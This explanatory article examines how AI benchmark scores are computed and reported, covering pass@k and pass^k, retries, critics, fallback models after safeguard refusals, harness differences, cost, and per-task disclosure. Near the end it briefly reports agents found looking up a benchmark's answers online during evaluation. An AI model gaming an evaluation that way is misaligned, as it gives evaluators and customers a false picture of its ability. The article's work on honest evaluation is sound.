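The single-attempt ranking on AIME 2025 is not certain either. Grok 3's 77.3% must be an average, because one run of 30 questions can score 76.7% or 80% but nothing in between. xAI's text doesn't include the number of runs. If both scores were averages of four runs and the models varied as much as Phi-4-reasoning did on this test, the 9.3-point difference would have a standard error of about 4.5 points, so o3-mini-high is probably but not certainly ahead. Grok 3 mini's 90.8% also doesn't match a single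 vote on 30 questions, for which the nearest possible scores are 90.0% and 93.3%. xAI may have averaged several votes or given partial credit for ties.

The label also covered only some of the scores. After the AIME figure, xAI reports Grok 3 scores of 84.6% on GPQA and 79.4% on LiveCodeBench without stating k. Voting on LiveCodeBench would require a rule for deciding when two programs count as the same answer, so readers would need to know whether xAI used one.

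By August 2026, xAI's practice had changed. *The table was honest*, by Onyx Digital Intelligence, describes a Grok 4.6 launch page that compared four models on ten benchmarks and showed competitors with the best score on seven. For those competitors, xAI used the higher of the developer's own figure and any public result. This favors the competitors, so any lead xAI still shows is more convincing.

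### Wrong labels

Some published scores are correct but mislabeled. Khanal and colleagues report a "pass@8" of 25% for GPT-4o on τ-bench. They also write that the chance of at least one failure in eight runs is close to 75%, so the 25% is really pass^8, the chance that all eight runs succeed. They define pass^k correctly elsewhere in the paper, but a reader who copied "pass@8" into a table would make GPT-4o look as though it gained nothing from eight attempts. A pass@k below pass@1, or a pass^k above it, is a sign of this mistake.

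A more damaging error is to count test cases as attempts. *Beyond Pass@k: Measuring Reliability and Security of Agentic Code Generation* (Jiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) works through an example with one submission that passes four of its ten unit tests. Putting n = 10 and c = 4 into the pass@k formula gives a pass@5 of 97.6%. The calculation is the same as for Task 3 in the four-task example, but there the agent made ten separate attempts and four succeeded, while here it made one attempt, which failed. A second submission that passes two of five tests gets a pass@5 of 100%, because the only possible set of five tests includes the two passes.

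In simulated data with eight runs per task, the wrong calculation gave three agents an average pass@5 of 96.6%, while the correct one gave 4.2%. Jiang and colleagues describe the error as current practice, but they demonstrate it in only one piece of software, their own benchmark CodeBench, so their results don't establish how common it is.

Their corrected score could cause a new misunderstanding because they call it "reliability@k", although it is ordinary pass@k. They also describe it as measuring whether a single deliberate attempt succeeds, which is true only when k is 1. A shop that wants an agent to succeed every time could easily mistake it for pass^k.

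The share of tests passed can overstate the share of tasks an agent resolves. In a small trial by the same team, Claude Code attempted five SWE-bench Verified tasks once each. Its patches passed 80% of the hidden tests on average, but it resolved only one task. One failed patch passed all 644 tests of existing behavior but failed both tests of the requested change. Five tasks are far too few to rate the agent, but they show how much the two measures can differ.

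### Selection among attempts

The SWE-bench team's leaderboard for the Verified tasks accepts systems ranging from simple agent loops to ones that make several attempts and review them. Neighboring entries can therefore differ in how many patches the system produced before submitting one. *SOTA on SWE-Bench Verified with Inference-Time Scaling and Critic Model* gives an example from OpenHands, an open-source harness for coding agents. OpenHands resolved 60.6% of issues with one attempt, and 66.4% with five attempts and a critic, a model that scores finished attempts.

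Both scores are legitimate, but the second measures a system that needs at least five times as many agent runs.

Which tasks are counted can also depend on the results. OpenHands (2026) reports that a newer critic, choosing among eight runs, picked a successful one 73.8% of the time, compared with 57.9% for a random choice. Both figures cover only tasks on which at least one run succeeded and at least one failed. This is a sensible way to test a critic, since its choice makes no difference when all runs succeed or all fail. But it excludes every task the agent never solved, so a perfect critic would score 100%. The 15.9-point gain would also shrink on the full benchmark, to 6.4 points if 40% of all tasks had mixed results.

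Evaluators can select among settings as well as attempts. OpenAI states that its GPT-6 Astra scores are "the maximum at any effort". When several effort levels perform about equally well, reporting the maximum tends to raise the score, just as publishing the best of several runs does. The scores in one column may also come from different effort levels, so a customer who uses a single level may not be able to match all of them.

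A model can score higher at a cheaper effort level than at the most expensive one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5, its technical report on the model, originally stated that the model did best on Vending-Bench at max effort. Two days later, Anthropic corrected this to high effort. A reader who relied on the first version might have paid for more reasoning and got a worse result.

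### Devstral-Small's retries

Devstral-Small's 46.8% on SWE-bench Verified came from up to three attempts at each issue. According to *Devstral*, the first attempt used temperature 0 and the others 0.1, and later patches took precedence over earlier ones.

| Round | Tasks attempted | Share of all 500 tasks resolved | Empty patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 43.0% | 7.6% |
| 2 | 191 | 45.8% | 0% |
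| 3 | 121 | 46.8% | 0% |

The paper doesn't state what triggered a retry, but the counts rule out two possibilities. The second round covered 191 tasks. If every task that failed the benchmark's grader had been retried, it would have covered all 285 tasks left unresolved after the first round. Empty patches can't explain all the retries either, because only 38 tasks had an empty patch. At least 153 of the retried tasks already had a non-empty patch.

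The most likely trigger is that the agent had not reported that it was done. In this protocol, an attempt ends when the agent reports that it is done or reaches its turn limit. The harness can detect which of these happened without knowing whether the patch is correct, so if this was the trigger, 46.8% is the score of a system that anyone could deploy.

This score is neither pass@1 nor pass@3. Pass@1 was about 43% both in the first round here and in the same paper's temperature experiment, where pass@3 was at least 55.4%.

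Rastogi and colleagues defend the protocol by arguing that up to three attempts per task give results about as robust as running every task many times and averaging, with far fewer runs. The three rounds took 812 runs, or 1.6 per task, whereas running the full benchmark three times would have taken 1,500.

Unlike averaging, retrying raised the score, by 3.8 points. It probably did little for precision, because the final result is still one pass or fail for each of 500 tasks. The table shows that retries resolved more issues and eliminated empty patches, but showing that the score is stable would require repeating the whole protocol several times and comparing the totals.

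The retries matter more in some of the paper's comparisons than in others. One chart compares Devstral-Small with other open models under the same harness and protocol, which is fair. Another compares it with models in other harnesses, including GPT-4.1-mini, which it beats by more than 20%. The 3.8 points gained from retries are too few to explain that lead, but they could change the ranking of models with close scores. Reporting both 43.0% in one attempt and 46.8% with up to three would have suited both comparisons.

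### Crashes, refusals and missing runs

Evaluators have good reason to repeat a run when a server goes down, since the outage doesn't reflect the agent's ability. But choosing which runs to repeat after seeing their grades can inflate the score. Suppose an agent succeeds on 60% of its runs, and 10% of runs contain a network warning that doesn't affect the result. If the team repeats only the failed runs with a warning, it repeats 4% of all runs, and 60% of those repeats succeed. The reported score rises to 62.4%, although each retry looked reasonable. Repeating every run with a warning would leave the expected score at 60%.

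Zhu and colleagues recommend that benchmarks detect interruptions to outside services and stop the evaluation, so that users know about them. Undetected interruptions can lower or raise an agent's score. Kapoor and colleagues warn in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* that harnesses can fail silently, which makes an agent look worse than it is. But Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that does nothing passes 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks. In some of these tasks, the customer asks for a change the rules forbid, and the grader accepts an unchanged database as the correct outcome. An agent that crashed at the start of such a task could therefore pass it.

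Refusals have become a common problem with the strongest models. Safeguards can stop Claude Fable 5 from working on a request related to cybersecurity or biology. In Anthropic's Claude Code harness, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, then takes over. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* explains that Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log event, so evaluators had to search the logs to see which model had answered. Evaluators who used Fable 5 through Anthropic's API got a refusal and had to either score a failure or retry with Opus 4.8.

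Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) shows how much a score can depend on how results are counted when a fallback model helped produce them. On the command-line benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.1, a fallback model helped with 23 of 267 results. Vals AI published one score that included those results and another that counted all 23 as failures. The two scores, about 85% and 79%, correspond to 227 and 211 successes, so 16 of the 23 must have been successes. Excluding the 23 results altogether would give a third score of 211 out of 244, or about 86%.

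| Treatment of the 23 results | Successes | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the fallback model's results | 227 of 267 | 85.0% |
| Count them as failures | 211 of 267 | 79.0% |
| Drop them | 211 of 244 | 86.5% |

The first score suits a customer whose software will also switch models, and the second suits one who will use Fable 5.1 alone. Dropping the results gives the highest score and is the hardest to justify, because it leaves only the tasks the model did not refuse. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) reports that OpenAI claimed a 5.5-point lead over Claude Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, and noted that Fable's result excludes nine tasks that used a fallback model.

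Even a small number of missing runs can affect a model's score. Khanal and colleagues planned 23,760 runs and completed 23,392, and they attribute the difference only to removing duplicates. The missing 368 runs are 1.5% of the total, so they could shift an average over all models by at most about 1.5 points. But if they all belonged to one of the ten models, they would be 15% of its 2,376 planned runs. Readers would need a count of completed runs for each model to rule this out.

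A similar calculation shows how much dropped tasks could change a score. Epoch AI uses only the 484 of 500 tasks that it has validated on its own systems, according to its *SWE-bench Verified* page. A model that solves 387 of them scores 80.0%. On the full set, it would score between 77.4% and 80.6%, depending on how many of the other 16 it solved. That difference is small enough to ignore for most purposes, but it could change the ranking of two models whose scores are a point apart.

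### Different settings in one table

Score tables often combine results from different harnesses. In a comparison by R&D World (2026), Claude Fable 5 scores 84.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and GPT-5.5 scores 83.4%. The GPT-5.5 score comes from OpenAI's Codex harness, while Agentpedia lists mini-SWE-agent as the harness for the Claude models. Koc and colleagues found a ten-point gap between two harnesses running the same model, so Claude Fable 5's 0.9-point lead is not evidence that it is the better model.

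OpenAI's table for GPT-6 Astra has a similar problem in its Terminal-Bench-Science row. It lists Claude Opus 5 at 30.0%, which matches the public leaderboard, but Anthropic reports 29.0%. It lists Claude Fable 5 at 21.4%, but Anthropic's tests gave 24.7%. These differences are unsurprising, since Vellum gives standard errors of 3.5 to 4.5 points for Anthropic's figures. Astra's 64.6% is far higher than both models' scores, whichever source is used.

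Limits on a run can have a larger effect. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5% on a set of recent browser vulnerabilities, which OpenAI attributes in a footnote to the benchmark's 300-turn limit. Sol scored 11.5% when it hit fewer limits. Astra scored 39.0%, which is about 7 times Sol's first score and about 3.4 times its second.

A footnote may also apply to only one side of a comparison. On ARC-AGI-3, which tests how well a model learns unfamiliar games, OpenAI reports 99.9% for Astra and 7.8% for Sol. The footnote says Astra ran in OpenAI's own harness with two changed settings but doesn't mention Sol. If Sol used the standard settings, part of the 92-point gap comes from the harness.

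Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026) labels its scores as pass@1 and gives a margin of error for each. Fable 5 scored 65.5% and the next four models scored between 40.8% and 45.3%, with margins of about six points. Two of those four are labeled as running at high effort, one at xhigh and one at max. These differences are unlikely to explain Fable 5's lead, but the order of the other four could easily change.

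SWE-bench's "Bash Only" leaderboard avoids much of this by running every model in the same mini-SWE-agent setup, which the maintainers don't tune for higher scores. A model may do better in a harness designed for it, so the leaderboard is more useful for comparing models than for predicting how a finished product will perform.

| Score | Runs behind each task's result | Setting that affects comparisons |
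|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 on AIME 2025 | 64, combined by a vote | xAI's highest level of computing per question |
| Devstral-Small on SWE-bench Verified | One to three, with later patches preferred | Temperature 0, then 0.1 |
| Claude Fable 5 on SWE-bench Verified | Five, averaged | A fallback model can take over |
| Terminal-Bench-Science leaderboard | Three | Claude Code harness for Opus 5 |
| GPT-6 Astra on most benchmarks | Not given | The best result at any effort level |

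A list of settings can go out of date. Vals AI lists its temperature and samplers for Fable 5.1 as "default", which is accurate, but a later reader will learn little from it if the default changes. Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers replace a model's weights without changing its name. They also found that OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to other providers, could by default serve differently compressed versions of a model under one name. Evaluators should record the provider and the dates of the runs as well as the model's name.

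### Cost per result

A model's token price is a poor guide to what a score cost to produce. GPT-6.2 Astra costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists the same prices for Fable 5.2. Yet OpenAI reports that Astra's result on Agents' Last Exam cost 5% as much as Fable's. Because the list prices are identical, most of that twentyfold difference must come from how many tokens each model used and how much of its input the provider could reuse from a cache at a discount.

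Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* is closer to what a buyer needs. It states the effort level and the fallback rule in the heading, and reports an average of $26.54 and 44 minutes per task on the company's Intelligence Index. Fable 5.2 ranked first of 74 models on score and last of 73 on cost, so a buyer with thousands of routine tasks could reasonably choose another model.

The cost of a system that makes several attempts should include every attempt, even the ones it discards. OpenHands reports that its critic could let an agent stop after 1.35 attempts on average instead of always making eight, but a price per attempt wouldn't show that saving. For a score like Grok 3's 93.3%, a price per attempt would cover only one of the 64 answers used to produce it.

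### Publishing the counts

The most useful addition to a score is a file with one line per task, giving the task's name, the number of graded runs and the number of successes. Readers can then compute pass@1, pass@k and pass^k for any k up to the number of runs, along with their standard errors. They can also use the task names to make a paired comparison with another agent. Even for 500 tasks, the file would be small.

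Totals for each task are not enough if runs shared something that changed between batches, such as a cache. Publishing each run's result, date and batch lets readers check for this and see whether crashes occurred mainly on hard tasks or on one day.

To compute a majority-vote score, readers need the number of runs that gave each answer, because the result depends on whether the wrong answers agree. For Task 3 in the four-task example, the line could read "correct 4, wrong A 3, wrong B 2, wrong C 1, no answer 0". Labels such as A and B are enough, and using them avoids publishing the correct answers, which developers might accidentally include in training data.

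Full logs are better still where privacy and security allow, because they can reveal problems that success counts alone don't. Kapoor and colleagues shared the logs of all 21,730 runs in their study. Using a language model to help examine logs, they found agents looking up a benchmark's answers online. They also found that one τ-bench harness had leaked information about the tasks to the agent, and they excluded its results.

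### One score, reported twice

Suppose a company announces that its agent scores 72% on a test of 200 office tasks, ahead of the leading rival's 61%. The 72% could come from one lucky run, a majority vote, or the best of several attempts. A complete report might contain the following information.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Runs | 200 tasks, five runs each, 1,000 graded runs |
| Scores | pass@1 55.8%, pass@5 72.0%, pass^5 37.0% |
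| Standard error of pass@1 | 0.9 points on these tasks, 3.0 points for similar new tasks |
| Selection | None. The pass@5 score relies on the benchmark's grader, which customers don't have |
| Repeated or dropped runs | An outage stopped 12 runs, and the team repeated all 12 before any grading. Another 31 reached the step limit and count as failures. The team dropped none |
| Settings | Model and harness versions with dates, temperature 1, top-p 0.95, medium effort, 100 steps, all chosen on 50 other tasks |
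| Cost | $0.90 per run, or $4.50 for five attempts at a task |
| Rival's score | 61.0%, from its developer's announcement, with one run per task in a different harness |

The company would also publish the result for each task. Grouped by number of successes, the 200 tasks look like this.

| Successes in five runs | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of tasks | 56 | 16 | 14 | 16 | 24 | 74 |

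The 72% in the announcement is the share of tasks that the agent solved at least once in five runs. With one attempt each, the agent trails its rival by 5.2 points, and the different harness may account for some of that. A customer who can check results and pay for three attempts can calculate a pass@3 of 68.1% from the counts. If the customer needs five correct runs in a row on the same task, the agent should be expected to manage this on 37% of tasks.
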